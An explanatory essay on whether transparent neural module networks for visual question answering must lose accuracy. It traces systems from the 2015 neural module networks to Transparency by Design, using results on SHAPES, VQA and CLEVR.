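# Do transparent modular neural networks have to be less accurate?

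## What is a transparent modular network, and what would make its accuracy cost inherent?

In visual question answering, a machine-learning system receives an image and a question about it in ordinary language, and returns a short answer. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) proposed the free-form version of the task, with questions such as "How many slices of pizza are there?" The usual approach at the time was a single neural network with a fixed structure, which turned the image and the question into numbers, combined them, and picked an answer from a fixed list. Such a network is called a black-box model because a person can't readily interpret its intermediate computations.

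A neural module network has a different structure for each question. In *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks*, Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2015) observed that "where is the dog?" and "what color is the dog?" share the step of finding the dog. They gave each step its own small neural network, called a module, and reused it in every question that needs the step. The arrangement of modules for a question is called its layout, or program.

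These networks are transparent when a person can inspect what each module passes on. According to *Transparency by Design* (Mascharka, Tran and colleagues, 2018), the first module networks offered some transparency but did badly on complex questions, and a more accurate successor lost that transparency. A transparent model's accuracy cost is how much less accurate it is than the best black-box model with comparable data, image features and supervision.

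### Choosing a layout and executing it

Every system of this kind has two parts, which *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning* (Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues, 2017) calls the program generator and the execution engine. The generator π reads the question q and produces a program z = π(q). The engine φ assembles the modules that z names, runs them on the image x, and produces an answer a = φ(x, z). The generator alone chooses the steps, and it does so without access to the image.

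Andreas and colleagues chose layouts with an off-the-shelf grammatical parser and hand-written rules. Johnson and colleagues instead trained a network to write the program as a sequence of module names, as did Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2017) in *Learning to Reason*. This training works much better when the training data includes some correct layouts, called expert layouts.

The modules usually learn from final answers alone, which is called end-task supervision. A "cat" module, for example, is not shown where the cats are. Andreas and colleagues stress that a module's name is a "notational convenience". The cat module is not fixed or even initialised as a recogniser of cats, and it has to learn to recognise them because doing so leads to correct answers.

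Later systems keep the two-part division. In *ViperGPT* (2023), a language model writes the layout as a Python program, and large pretrained vision models serve as the perception modules.

### One question, step by step

Mascharka and colleagues introduce the task with the question "What color is the cube to the right of the large metal sphere?" In the notation of CLEVR, a benchmark described below, its program has nine functions, and execution runs from the inside out:

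```
query_color(unique(filter_shape(cube,
  relate(right, unique(filter_shape(sphere,
    filter_material(metal, filter_size(large, scene()))))))))
```

Here `scene` returns all the objects, each `filter` keeps those with a given property, `unique` checks that exactly one object is left, `relate` finds everything on one side of that object, and `query_color` returns a colour. The network of Mascharka and colleagues has no module for `scene` or `unique`, which leaves six modules and a final classifier.

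| Module | Receives | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| Attention[large] | image features, a mask of all ones | mask over the large objects |
| Attention[metal] | image features, previous mask | mask over the large metal objects |
| Attention[sphere] | image features, previous mask | mask over the large metal sphere |
| Relate[right] | image features, previous mask | mask over the region to the sphere's right |
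| Attention[cube] | image features, previous mask | mask over the cube in that region |
| Query[color] | image features, previous mask | feature map that encodes the cube's colour |
| Classifier | feature map | a probability for each possible answer |

An attention mask is a grid with one number for each position in the image. In this network each number lies between zero and one, so a person can lay the grid over the picture and see the selected regions as bright patches. A feature map is a grid of the same height and width with many numbers at each position. It can carry colour, texture, shape and other information that later steps can use, but no one can read it by eye. On the 14×14 grid of the network's first version, a mask holds 196 numbers, while a feature map with 128 numbers per position holds 25,088.

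The image features in the table are a feature map from a network already trained to classify photographs. An Attention module multiplies the features at each position by the mask's value there, so that little remains of the features outside the selected region. Small learned filters then turn the result into a new mask. A Relate module works similarly but needs filters that together span the whole image, since an object at the far left can determine a region at the far right.

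Johnson and colleagues' 2017 engine can run the same program, but each of its modules takes in feature maps and returns feature maps of the same shape. The "sphere" step outputs thousands of numbers, which might encode the sphere's position, its colour, or something about the cube beside it, so there is no picture of a sphere to check. The modules' freedom to encode different kinds of information is a plausible reason for the engine's higher accuracy, but it also makes the engine opaque.

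### SHAPES, VQA and CLEVR

Most of the evidence comes from three benchmarks. Andreas and colleagues created SHAPES to test questions that need several steps, such as "is there a red shape above a circle?" Its images are simple arrangements of coloured shapes on a 3×3 grid. It has 244 distinct yes-or-no questions and 15,616 image-question pairs. Each question comes with a correct parse, from which researchers can derive an expert layout.

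The VQA dataset of Agrawal and colleagues has 204,721 photographs, 614,163 questions about them, and a smaller set of clip-art scenes. Online workers wrote the questions and were told to stump a "smart robot" with something any human could answer from the picture. Ten other people answered each question. An answer earns full credit if at least three of the ten gave it, two thirds if two did, and one third if one did. Most questions are four to ten words long, and many need only one or two facts from the image. The dataset contains no programs, and the layouts that Andreas and colleagues' parser produced for the questions never exceeded four modules. The questions are difficult because they require recognising real objects and knowing things about the world.

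*CLEVR* (Johnson, Li and colleagues, 2016) instead made the images easy and the questions hard. It has 100,000 computer-rendered images, each showing three to ten cubes, spheres or cylinders in two sizes, two materials and eight colours. It also has about a million machine-generated questions, each with a correct program of up to 20 functions. The generator rejects questions that are ill-posed or degenerate. "What color is the cube to the right of the sphere?" is ill-posed if several cubes are to the right of the sphere, and degenerate if the scene has only one cube, because the sphere is then irrelevant. The majority vote of three online workers was correct for 92.6% of a sample of questions.

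CLEVR's programs let researchers separate layout errors from execution errors, which VQA does not allow. But CLEVR's world is tiny and closed. Johnson, Li and colleagues, who created CLEVR, warned that a hand-built system with explicit knowledge of that world might score well and fail everywhere else.

### Transparency, faithfulness and explanations after the fact

Mascharka and colleagues define transparency as the ability to examine each module's intermediate output and understand its behaviour "at a high level". They count a module's output as interpretable if it visibly highlights the correct regions of the image. In the worked example, this criterion applies to the five masks but not to the output of the Query step, which is a feature map. They justify the exception by saying that "what color" has no region of its own to highlight.

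This standard is less demanding than some others. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) distinguishes several senses of transparency. The most demanding requires that a person could step through the entire calculation in reasonable time, which no one could do here. A transparent module network comes closer to what he calls decomposability, where every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. It has this property between its modules but not inside them, because the learned filters within the "metal" module are as unreadable as those of any other network.

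Faithfulness is a separate property, the degree to which a module performs the step that its name describes. A mask can be easy to read even if the module that produced it does a different job. In an example from Hu and colleagues, a network correctly answered a question about something to the right of a metallic red object, but the module for finding the red object had also picked up the word "right". They suggest that the module could do part of the next step's work by using the word to concentrate on the left half of the image, since that later step would look to the right.

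Correct answers do not rule this out. In one CLEVR scene both cubes are brown, so a network can answer "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?" without finding the cylinder. *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (2020) finds that ordinary training does not produce faithful modules. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes a faithful interpretation, which reflects a model's actual reasoning, from a plausible one, which merely convinces people. A neat-looking mask is at least plausible, but checking whether it is faithful requires measurement.

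Explanations added after training, which Lipton calls post-hoc, may tell a person something useful about a prediction without showing how the model works. Johnson and colleagues used this kind of explanation for their opaque modules, in the form of a picture of the image regions to which the final answer scores were most sensitive. Mascharka and colleagues found such pictures unreliable for steps in the middle of a program. When they changed the last module from "query color" to "query size", the picture for an earlier step changed too, although that step had done the same computation. The method works backward from the answer, so the picture for one step also depends on all the steps after it. A mask in a transparent network avoids this problem because it is the actual input to the next module.

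### What "inherent" could mean

Ryan Soklaski, one of the designers of the 2018 network, said in MIT News' *Artificial intelligence system uses transparent, human-like reasoning to solve problems* that progress in visual reasoning had reduced interpretability. He was describing what had happened so far, and machine learning researchers disagree about whether it had to happen. According to *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025), one camp expects accuracy to fall as explainability rises, and another regards the conflict as uncommon in practice. The question is hard to settle partly because "inherent" can refer to claims that need quite different evidence.

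The boldest claim is that no transparent model can represent the best solution. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) says the trade-off arises when "no interpretable model exists within the set of accurate models." *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite and Ben-David, 2020) also treats interpretability as a restriction on the models that training may choose from, which lowers accuracy in some cases but not in others. In module networks, most intermediate results have to fit into a mask, which records an object's location but not its properties. This doesn't hurt the worked example, because every result before the last is a location. "Is anything the same color as the small cube?" seems harder, because the network has to carry a colour from one object to the others. Mascharka and colleagues give the module direct access to the image features, so that it can look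 up the colour and return only a mask. They still use feature maps to compare the properties of two objects.

The representation claim would gain support if mask-passing networks remained less accurate on some kind of question even with correct layouts, equal image features and several attempts at better modules. A proof that a mask cannot carry the necessary information would be stronger evidence. The claim is much easier to refute, at least for a given dataset, because one transparent model that matches the best black box is enough. The obvious candidate is the 2018 network, which scored 99.1% on CLEVR.

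A weaker claim is that a good transparent model exists but is harder to find in training or needs more labels. Hu and colleagues trained the same architecture in two ways on CLEVR, which tests this claim. Their network reached 69.0% when it had to discover layouts from answers alone, and 83.7% when it first imitated expert layouts and then explored on its own. On SHAPES it reached 96.19% from scratch and 100% with imitation. Both runs had the same modules and the same space of possible layouts, so the run from scratch could have reached the better solution but didn't find it. Johnson and colleagues explain that this search is hard because the generator must produce the right program without information about what the functions mean, while the engine must learn the functions from programs that may be wrong.

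It is less clear that transparency causes the need for labels. Johnson and colleagues' modules are opaque, and their system also needed some correct programs, so the need seems to come from choosing a layout rather than from passing readable masks. To show that transparency is the cause, someone would have to train mask-passing and feature-map-passing modules with the same number of expert layouts and find that the mask-passing modules needed more. Hu and colleagues also report that an attention-based black-box model trained without any layouts scored 68.5%, almost the same as their network trained from scratch, though the two used different image features.

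The third claim is that the loss came from design choices that researchers can change, and so is not inherent. Researchers can test this by holding the layouts fixed, keeping the masks readable, and replacing some other component. Hu and colleagues trained the 2015 modules on the same expert layouts as their own and got 72.1% on CLEVR, against 78.9% for their modules after imitation alone. They credit a change in how the words of the question reach each module. The gain was uneven, and the older modules did better at comparing the colours of two objects, 74.4% to 52.5%. But both sets of modules pass masks, so transparency cannot explain the difference. Image resolution is another such choice. Mascharka and colleagues saw from their masks that a 14×14 grid blurred neighbouring objects together and a 28×28 grid separated them.

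A low score alone is consistent with all three claims, and the claims are harder to tell apart on photographs. VQA doesn't provide correct programs for its questions, so Hu and colleagues had to build their "expert" layouts from a grammatical parse of each question. If a transparent network scores lower on VQA, the cause may be the masks or the layouts it learned from.

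## Why did the first modular networks do badly on complex questions?

The neural module network of 2015 answered questions about coloured shapes well, but its parser, which turned each question into a layout of modules, worked badly on CLEVR. When other researchers supplied correct layouts, the network still got more than a quarter of CLEVR's questions wrong, so the modules were also a source of error.

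### From a sentence to a network

Andreas and colleagues began with the Stanford Parser, an existing program that finds the grammatical relations between words and reduces each word to its dictionary form. Hand-written rules then kept the words connected to the question word and dropped minor ones such as articles. "What color is the truck" became `color(truck)`, and "is there a circle next to a square" became `is(circle, next-to(square))`.

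The shape of this expression determines the layout. Each innermost word becomes an `attend` module. A word in the middle becomes `re-attend` if it has one input and `combine` if it has two. The outermost word becomes `measure` in a yes-or-no question and `classify` in any other. The network doesn't learn to choose the layout, so a wrong parse always produces a wrong layout.

| Module | Receives | Returns | Example |
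|---|---|---|---|
| `attend` | image features | mask | `attend[dog]` marks the dogs |
| `re-attend` | one mask | mask | `re-attend[above]` moves the marked region upward |
| `combine` | two masks | mask | `combine[and]` keeps the overlap |
| `classify` | image features, one mask | a probability for each answer | `classify[color]` names the colour of the marked region |
| `measure` | one mask | a probability for each answer | `measure[is]` judges whether anything is marked |

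The word in brackets selects a set of learned weights. `attend[red]` and `attend[circle]` each apply a weight vector to the image features at every position, but the two vectors are different. `re-attend` passes the whole mask through a small network that compresses it to 32 numbers and expands it again.

For "Is there a red shape above a circle?", the layout has five modules:

```
measure[is](combine[and](attend[red],
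                         re-attend[above](attend[circle])))
```

One `attend` module marks the red shapes and another marks the circles. `re-attend` shifts the circle mask to the area above the circles, `combine` keeps the red shapes in that area, and `measure` checks whether any remain. The numbers in these masks don't have to add up to a fixed total, so a mask over three shapes can hold more activation than a mask over one. `measure` depends on this because it has to determine existence or quantity without access to the image.

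Andreas and colleagues trained all the modules together. The VQA layouts used 1,995 word-specific modules, each with its own weights, so the weights for common words got far more training than those for rare words. The researchers found they needed a training algorithm that adapts the step size for each weight separately.

The complete system also included an LSTM, a network that reads a sentence word by word. It made its own prediction from the question, with no readable steps. The system took a geometric average of this prediction and the modular network's, with weights that depended on the question and the image. Andreas and colleagues gave two reasons for adding the LSTM. First, the parser reduces both "what is flying?" and "what are flying?" to `what(fly)`, although the answers should be "kite" and "kites". Second, the LSTM can learn which answers are likely in general, for example that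 bears are usually brown.

This averaging limits what a person can learn from the masks. Suppose the modules give a bear in a photograph a probability of 0.7 for "black" and 0.3 for "brown", while the LSTM gives 0.1 and 0.9. With equal weights, the score for each answer is the square root of the product of its two probabilities, which is about 0.26 for "black" and 0.52 for "brown". The system answers "brown" because of the LSTM, so the mask doesn't explain the answer even if it marks the bear perfectly.

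### Results on SHAPES and VQA

On SHAPES, the module network scored 90.6%. A black-box baseline that combined image features with an LSTM scored 65.3%, barely above the 63.0% from always giving the more common answer. On questions that needed six modules, the longest in the dataset, the module network scored 85.2% and the baseline 61.7%. Andreas and colleagues also trained a version of the module network without six-module questions, and it scored 89.7% when tested on them. The modules could therefore work in longer layouts than any in the training data.

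SHAPES did not test the parser, however. According to Hu and colleagues, the 2015 network used the dataset's correct parse for each question in training and testing. The network also needed only eight word-specific modules, and the SHAPES images had only nine grid positions.

VQA tested the whole system, including the parser. The table shows the accuracies Andreas and colleagues report on test-dev, the development portion of the test set.

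| System | Yes/no | Number | Other | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, question only | 78.2% | 35.7% | 26.6% | 48.8% |
| Black box with image and question | 78.9% | 35.2% | 36.4% | 53.7% |
| Modules alone | 69.4% | 30.7% | 22.7% | 42.7% |
| Modules and LSTM | 77.7% | 37.2% | 39.3% | 54.8% |

The modules alone did worse than an LSTM that received only the question, not the image. But the combined system beat that LSTM by six points overall and by almost 13 points on "other" questions, which ask mostly about objects and their attributes. Evidently, the modules supplied useful visual information but lacked the grammar and likely answers that the LSTM provided.

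So the 2015 system needed an unreadable part to reach its published accuracy. But the 42.7% score doesn't show how much accuracy the system lost by passing masks, because the parser had already discarded words that affect the answer. A network that passed feature maps between its modules would also have trouble telling "kite" from "kites" if it received only `what(fly)`.

Adding the modules to the LSTM did not improve its accuracy on yes-or-no questions. Andreas and colleagues attributed this to overfitting, based on the accuracies on the training set, meaning that the network had learned details of the training examples that did not carry over to new ones. They recommended redesigning the `measure` module.

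### Choosing among several parses

Andreas and colleagues inspected the first 50 parses in the VQA training set and found that the parser handled 80–90% of questions about simple properties correctly but did worse on complicated questions. For example, it turned "are these people most likely experiencing a work day?" into `be(people, likely)` when the useful expression was `is(people, work)`.

Soon afterwards, *Learning to Compose Neural Networks for Question Answering* (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2016) introduced the dynamic neural module network, which chooses among several layouts. It still starts from a grammatical parse, but it turns nouns, verbs and prepositional phrases into fragments of a layout and combines different subsets of them into candidate layouts. A small network scores the candidates, and the system samples one and runs it. Training then makes that layout more or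 less likely to be chosen, depending on how much probability it gave to the correct answer. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its own choices, so no one has to label the correct layout.

The dynamic network did only slightly better on VQA, scoring 59.4% on test-dev against 58.6% for a later version of the fixed-layout network. Layouts with only `find`, `and` and `describe` modules worked best, which suggests that VQA questions rarely required complicated layouts. Choosing a layout mattered more on a small set of geography questions that the network answered from a database. After Andreas and colleagues modified the set to distinguish "What cities are in Texas?" from "Are there any cities in Texas?", the dynamic network scored 42.9% and the fixed one 35.7%.

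On VQA, the dynamic network's answers also depended partly on a computation that people can't read. An extra layer added a contribution from the question's LSTM encoding to the modules' output before the network chose an answer.

### The parser on CLEVR

This method handled CLEVR's longer questions poorly. Johnson and colleagues, who created CLEVR, ran the dynamic network's parsing rules on 10,000 questions each from VQA and CLEVR. The rules produced no layout fragments for 7.8% of the VQA questions and 28.9% of the CLEVR questions. In those cases the system used a default layout, which ignores the structure of the question.

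Many of the other CLEVR questions also got unusable layouts. Johnson and colleagues later published the parser's output for ten random CLEVR questions, and none captures the whole question. Four are the default layout, including the one for the short question "The tiny cube has what color?", so length was not the only difficulty. For "What material is the big purple cylinder?", the fragments include "big" and "purple" but not the cylinder. For "Are there more small blue spheres than tiny green things?", they include only "blue" and "sphere", so the network would have nothing to compare.

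Better parsing alone would not have solved the problem. The 2016 rules allow at most one conjunction in a layout, and they turn a prepositional phrase into one relation applied to one noun. One question from Johnson and colleagues is about the size of a cylinder to the left of a brown metal object, which is to the left of a big sphere. The network must use the sphere to find the metal object before it can look for the cylinder, and the rules cannot build a layout that chains these two relations.

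Johnson and colleagues left module networks out of their 2017 comparison on CLEVR because the parser failed. Later papers quote a CLEVR score for the 2015 design that comes from Hu and colleagues, who bypassed the design's parser.

### Correct layouts and black-box models

Hu and colleagues trained the 2015 modules on expert layouts derived from CLEVR's programs and got 72.1% accuracy. The next table compares this with two black-box models and with people. Both black boxes read the question with an LSTM, then focus on parts of the image in successive rounds. One ends with a single linear layer and the other with a larger classifier. The linear model's scores come from Hu and colleagues, and those for the larger classifier and for people come from Johnson and colleagues' 2017 comparison.

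| System | Overall | Existence | Counting | Name a colour | Compare sizes | Compare colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box, linear final layer | 68.5% | 71.1% | 52.2% | 81% | 52% | 55% |
| Black box, larger classifier | 73.2% | 77.9% | 59.7% | 73.1% | 72.3% | 71.2% |
| 2015 modules, expert layouts | 72.1% | 79.3% | 52.5% | 68.9% | 80.7% | 74.4% |
| People | 92.6% | 96.6% | 86.7% | 95.0% | 94.0% | 98.0% |

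The early module network was far less accurate than people but about as accurate as the black boxes of its time, though its strengths were different. It did best on comparisons, where the linear black box scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. CLEVR's creators suggested that this black box could not attend to two objects at once. A module network with the right layout avoids this problem by giving each object its own mask. However, the linear black box was 12 points better at naming an object's colour, which depends more on reading the image than on arranging steps.

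The module network had one advantage in this comparison, because its training data included layouts while the black boxes learned from answers alone. The image features may also have differed, so we can't tell from these scores whether transparency reduced accuracy in 2017. The black-box scores were also sensitive to small design changes. When Johnson and colleagues replaced the linear layer with the larger classifier in their own experiments, accuracy rose from 69.8% to 73.2%, mostly because the model became better at making comparisons.

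### A network that learns its layouts

The end-to-end module network of Hu and colleagues needs no parser at test time. One LSTM reads the question, and a second generates the layout one module at a time. It generates the inputs to an operation before the operation itself, so `count(relocate(find()))` becomes the sequence `find`, `relocate`, `count`. Every layout corresponds to exactly one such sequence, so the network can choose from all possible layouts, not just those a parser produces.

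The network also changes how words reach the modules. Each time the second LSTM chooses a module, it gives every word in the question a weight αᵢ, and these weights add up to one. If wᵢ is the vector of numbers that represents word i, the module receives

x_txt = Σᵢ αᵢwᵢ

This is called soft attention because the module receives a weighted mixture of words instead of a single word. For the question "how many other things are there of the same size as the matte ball?", `find` might receive mostly "matte ball" and `relocate` mostly "size". `find` transforms its mixture, multiplies it with the image features at each position, and turns the result into a mask. One set of `find` weights therefore serves every word, whereas the 2015 network had to learn `attend[red]` and `attend[blue]` separately. This flexibility also let the module in the earlier example pick up the word "right".

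The `relocate` module replaces `re-attend` and receives image features as well as a mask. It adds up the features in the marked region to describe the object there, then uses this description and the words to score every other position. A new `compare` module likewise uses the image features under two masks. The modules still pass only masks to each other, so none of these changes made the intermediate results harder to read.

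SHAPES gives the clearest evidence that the new modules were better. The 2017 network scored 100% after imitating layouts built from the correct parses. Hu and colleagues list the 2015 network at 90.80%. In the original paper, that score belongs to a version trained without six-module questions, but the standard version scored almost the same, 90.6%. The 2015 network had the correct parse even at test time, while the 2017 network had to predict its layouts, so better layouts cannot explain the improvement. However, the two systems used different small networks to process the images, so some of the gain may have come from those networks rather than the modules.

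### Imitation, then exploration

Training has to improve the layouts and the modules together. The aim is to minimise the expected error

L(θ) = E[ℓ(θ, l)], with the layout l drawn from p(l | q; θ)

where θ stands for all the learned weights, q is the question, and ℓ is the error in the answer when the network uses layout l. Ordinary training can't pass a correction back through the choice of a layout, since the network either includes a module or leaves it out. Hu and colleagues therefore sample one layout per question and estimate the direction of change as

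(ℓ − b) ∇log p(l | q; θ) + ∇ℓ

Here b is a running average of recent errors. The first term makes the sampled layout less likely in future if its error was larger than b, and more likely if its error was smaller. The second term improves the modules in the ordinary way.

Starting from expert layouts makes the task easier. In the imitation stage, the network learns to reproduce the expert layout for each question while its modules learn to answer with that layout. Hu and colleagues then discard the expert layouts and let the network explore with the method above.

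The expert layouts were modified versions of CLEVR's programs, because modules in this network can pass only masks to each other. A CLEVR program can, for example, extract two colours and then test whether they are equal, but a colour is not a mask. Hu and colleagues wrote rules that simplified each program until every intermediate result was a mask, and then matched each remaining function to the most similar module.

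| Training of the 2017 network | Overall | Existence | Counting | Name a colour | Compare sizes | Compare colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration from scratch | 69.0% | 72.7% | 55.1% | 74.0% | 50.1% | 53.9% |
| Imitation | 78.9% | 83.3% | 63.3% | 80.2% | 89.4% | 52.5% |
| Imitation, then exploration | 83.7% | 85.7% | 68.5% | 84.8% | 92.6% | 82.8% |

Without expert layouts, the network did no better than guessing when it compared the sizes of two objects. It could recognise sizes, since it named an object's size correctly 88.1% of the time. It probably never found a layout that located both objects and compared them.

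Imitating expert layouts fixed size comparisons but not colour comparisons, which improved by 30 points only after further exploration. Hu and colleagues concluded that the expert layouts were not the best possible. For one question, about whether two objects shared a material, the network learned to insert an extra `filter` module that removed areas without objects from the mask before the comparison. The modules also kept learning during exploration, so the new layouts may not account for the whole improvement. But the network used masks both before and after exploration, so the constraint they impose did not prevent the gain.

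Hu and colleagues' final model scored 83.7%, at least ten points above the black boxes in the earlier table. But Mascharka and colleagues list it at 88.8% overall in their 2018 comparison, without explaining the difference. Their row gives the same existence and counting scores as Hu and colleagues report, 85.7% and 68.5%, and no category above 90.0%. Those scores could average 88.8% only if counting questions were rare, which they are not in CLEVR. The same row gives 88.8% for comparing attributes, which matches the average of Hu and colleagues' four attribute-comparison scores. Most likely, someone copied the attribute-comparison score into the overall column by mistake.

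On VQA, the module network matched a strong black box. It scored 64.9% with image features from ResNet-152, a large network trained to classify photographs. MCB, the black-box model that won the 2016 VQA challenge, scored 64.7% with the same features. The shared features make this comparison fairer than the one on CLEVR, although the module network still had extra guidance from parse-based expert layouts, which it needed only in training.

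### Suspected causes of the low scores

Mascharka and colleagues say that the 2015 network struggled with long chains of reasoning and with context from across the image. This describes the difficulty, but several parts of the design could have produced it:

- The parser and its rules could not express many CLEVR questions. This was enough to make the original systems unusable on CLEVR, but it cannot explain the 72.1%, which Hu and colleagues obtained without the parser. An opaque network would have failed just as badly with the same layouts.
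- The 2015 modules had fixed word parameters, so what one module learned about "red" did not help another with "blue". Hu and colleagues credit soft attention over words for the rise from 72.1% to 78.9% with the same expert layouts. They changed other parts of the modules at the same time, however, and did not test the change in word handling alone.
- Some modules received only a mask. `re-attend` had to shift a region without seeing what was in the image, and `measure` had to count without seeing the objects. In the 2017 network, `relocate` gained access to the image but `count` did not, and counting remained its weakest category in the table above. Counting was hard for black boxes too, so the missing image features may be only part of the reason. This cause is related to transparency, but a module can receive image features and still return a readable mask.
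- The image features were coarse. For CLEVR, Hu and colleagues used a 15×10 grid, on which neighbouring objects can blur together. The quality of the features mattered as well. On VQA, replacing features from the older VGG-16 network with those from ResNet-152 raised their model from 61.9% to 64.2% after imitation, with the same modules.
- The search for layouts was hard. The 2017 network lost almost 15 points on CLEVR when it had to explore from scratch. This explains the 69.0%, but not the errors that remained after the network had learned from expert layouts.

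## How did modular networks become accurate, and did they have to become opaque?

Modular networks first did well on CLEVR in 2017, when Johnson and colleagues replaced readable masks with full feature maps and reached 96.9%. A year later, Mascharka and colleagues used masks again and scored 98.7% with the same program generator and the same kind of image features. So a modular network did not have to be opaque to be accurate on CLEVR, at least when its training data included correct programs. Without those programs, the best mask-passing network of the time scored 93.0%, about six points below the best model of any kind.

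### A learned program generator

Johnson and colleagues' program generator uses two LSTMs, like the layout generator in Hu and colleagues' 2017 network, but it writes the outermost function first and works inward. The system fills missing inputs with the whole scene if the sequence of functions ends too early, and drops the leftover functions if it runs too long. Every program it produces therefore runs, though it may be the wrong program.

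With a correct program for each of CLEVR's 700,000 training questions, Johnson and colleagues could train the generator and the execution engine separately. The generator learned to translate questions into programs, and the engine learned to answer questions with the correct programs. They also tried a cheaper method with three stages:

1. Train the generator on a small set of questions with correct programs.
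2. Freeze the generator, and train the engine on all the questions with the programs that the generator predicts.
3. Train both together on answers alone, with the kind of reinforcement learning described earlier.

| Correct programs in training | Overall | Counting | "Fewer than" questions | Compare sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700,000 | 96.9% | 92.7% | 99.0% | 99.8% |
| 18,000 | 95.4% | 90.1% | 97.1% | 99.0% |
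| 9,000 | 88.6% | 79.7% | 76.1% | 97.8% |

CLEVR has about 450,000 different programs, so 18,000 examples cover at most 4% of them. The generator must have learned how questions map to programs, because it could not have memorised the rest. With about 20,000 examples, it predicted nearly every program correctly. With 9,000, accuracy fell by 23 points on "fewer than" questions but by only two on size comparisons. Most of the extra errors probably came from wrong programs, since the engine still trained on every question.

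This generator solved the parsing problem that had prevented the earliest module networks from being used on CLEVR. It did not make the networks more opaque, because the programs it generates are readable lists of steps, whatever the modules pass to each other.

### Why the intermediate steps became unreadable

Each function in the engine has its own module with its own weights, but all the modules with one input have the same design. It is a residual block, which adds the result of a computation to the block's input:

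y = ReLU(x + F(x))

Here x is the incoming feature map, F(x) is the result of two layers of learned filters that each span 3×3 positions, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. A module with two inputs first merges them into one map, then processes it in the same way. Every map has 128 numbers at each of 14×14 positions, so any module can connect to any other. Johnson and colleagues could therefore let training alone determine what each module did, whereas earlier researchers had designed a different network for each kind of step.

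The wiring made the maps hard to read. Only the Scene module, at the start of a program, received image features. In "What color is the cube to the right of the large metal sphere?", the modules form a single chain from Scene to the answer, so information about the cube's colour has to pass through the "large", "metal" and "sphere" modules, although those are about a different object. If the "sphere" module passed on only the sphere's position, the network could not answer.

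So the output of the "sphere" module mixes the result of its own step with everything later steps might need. The residual design encourages this, because each module keeps its input by default and adds to it. The design doesn't specify which of the 128 numbers should hold a colour or a position, and training doesn't reward keeping them separate.

Johnson and colleagues' network scored 13 points higher than the mask-passing network of Hu and colleagues, which reached 83.7% in the same year. The difference could have come from the feature maps or from either of two other changes. Johnson and colleagues took their image features from ResNet-101, a newer network than the VGG-16 that Hu and colleagues used on CLEVR. They also gave each function its own set of filters, while Hu and colleagues used a single `find` module for all properties.

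### Black-box models without programs

Johnson and colleagues suggested that complex visual reasoning might require a model with explicit steps. Other researchers soon got similar or better results without using any of CLEVR's programs.

Santoro, Raposo and colleagues (2017), in *A simple neural network module for relational reasoning*, built the Relation Network, which compares every position in the image with every other position. It treats the features at each grid position as an "object" oᵢ and computes

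a = f( Σᵢⱼ g(oᵢ, oⱼ, q) )

where q is a vector for the question, g is a small network that looks at one pair, and f is another small network that turns the total into an answer. An 8×8 grid, for example, would give 4,096 pairs. The design suits CLEVR because so many of its questions relate two objects. It scored 95.5%, and it learned its image features from raw pixels instead of taking them from a network trained on photographs. The sum mixes all the pairs into one vector, so a person can't follow the answer back through a series of steps.

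Santoro and colleagues also retrained the attention-based black box that had scored 68.5% on CLEVR. With better settings and end-to-end training, it reached 76.6%. The early scores therefore understated what black boxes could do, and made the early module networks look more competitive than they were.

FiLM, from Perez, Strub and colleagues (2017), in *FiLM*, has a simpler mechanism. An ordinary image network processes the picture in four residual blocks, and the question adjusts each block. For each feature map F in a block, a second network reads the question and produces two numbers, γ and β. The block then replaces F with

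γF + β

If one map responds to metal surfaces, a large γ amplifies it, a γ of zero switches it off, and a negative γ reverses it. The same γ and β apply at every position, so the question can't directly select a region of the image. The question affects how the image is processed only through 1,024 numbers, a γ and a β for each of 128 maps in four blocks. That was enough for FiLM to reach 97.7% accuracy with ResNet-101 features and 97.6% from raw pixels. Mascharka and colleagues list FiLM at 97.6% because they cite an earlier report, *Learning Visual Reasoning Without Strong Priors* (Perez, de Vries and colleagues, 2017), which gives an error rate of 2.4%.

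The most accurate of these models was MAC, from Hudson and Manning (2018), in *Compositional Attention Networks for Machine Reasoning*. They criticised module networks for their rigid structure and their dependence on programs or hand-made parsers. MAC instead repeats one general-purpose cell 12 times. Each cell does the following:

1. It gives every word in the question a weight, and the weighted mixture of words becomes the instruction for this step.
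2. It scores every position in the image against the instruction and the current memory, and takes a weighted average of the image features.
3. It combines this average with the memory, a vector of 512 numbers, and passes the new memory to the next cell.

MAC scored 98.9% with 14×14 features from ResNet-101, which is less than half of FiLM's error rate.

Hudson and Manning did not consider MAC a black box, but it is best described as partly transparent. A person can see which words and which part of the image each cell used, and in Hudson and Manning's examples the cells moved from object to object in a sensible order. But the cells pass intermediate results through a memory of 512 numbers that have no readable meaning. The steps also have no names, so there is no definite standard for checking whether a cell used the right part of the image.

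One of Hudson and Manning's experiments suggests that readable parts don't always reduce accuracy. When they gave each cell the whole question instead of the weighted mixture of words, overall accuracy dropped by 18.5%. The word weights are one of the more readable parts of MAC, and they helped the network learn by restricting what each cell can do.

### Transparency by Design, module by module

Mascharka and colleagues tried to match the accuracy of Johnson and colleagues' engine while using masks that people could read. They kept the program generator unchanged and started from the same ResNet-101 features, but redesigned the modules.

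| Module | Computation | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | multiplies image features by the mask, applies two layers of 3×3 filters, reduces the result to one number per position | mask |
| Relate | multiplies image features by the mask, applies five layers of widely spaced filters, reduces the result | mask |
| Same | compares the features of the marked object with those at every other position | mask |
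| And, Or | takes the smaller or the larger of two masks at each position | mask |
| Query | works like Attention, without the final reduction | feature map |
| Compare | joins two feature maps and applies three layers of filters | feature map |

The most important change is that every module that needs image features receives them directly. In the worked example, the "sphere" module no longer has to preserve the cube's colour, because the Query module at the end can get it from the image features. The modules that select objects then only have to pass on a location. Mascharka and colleagues took this idea from Hu and colleagues' 2017 network and note that it prevents long programs from losing information.

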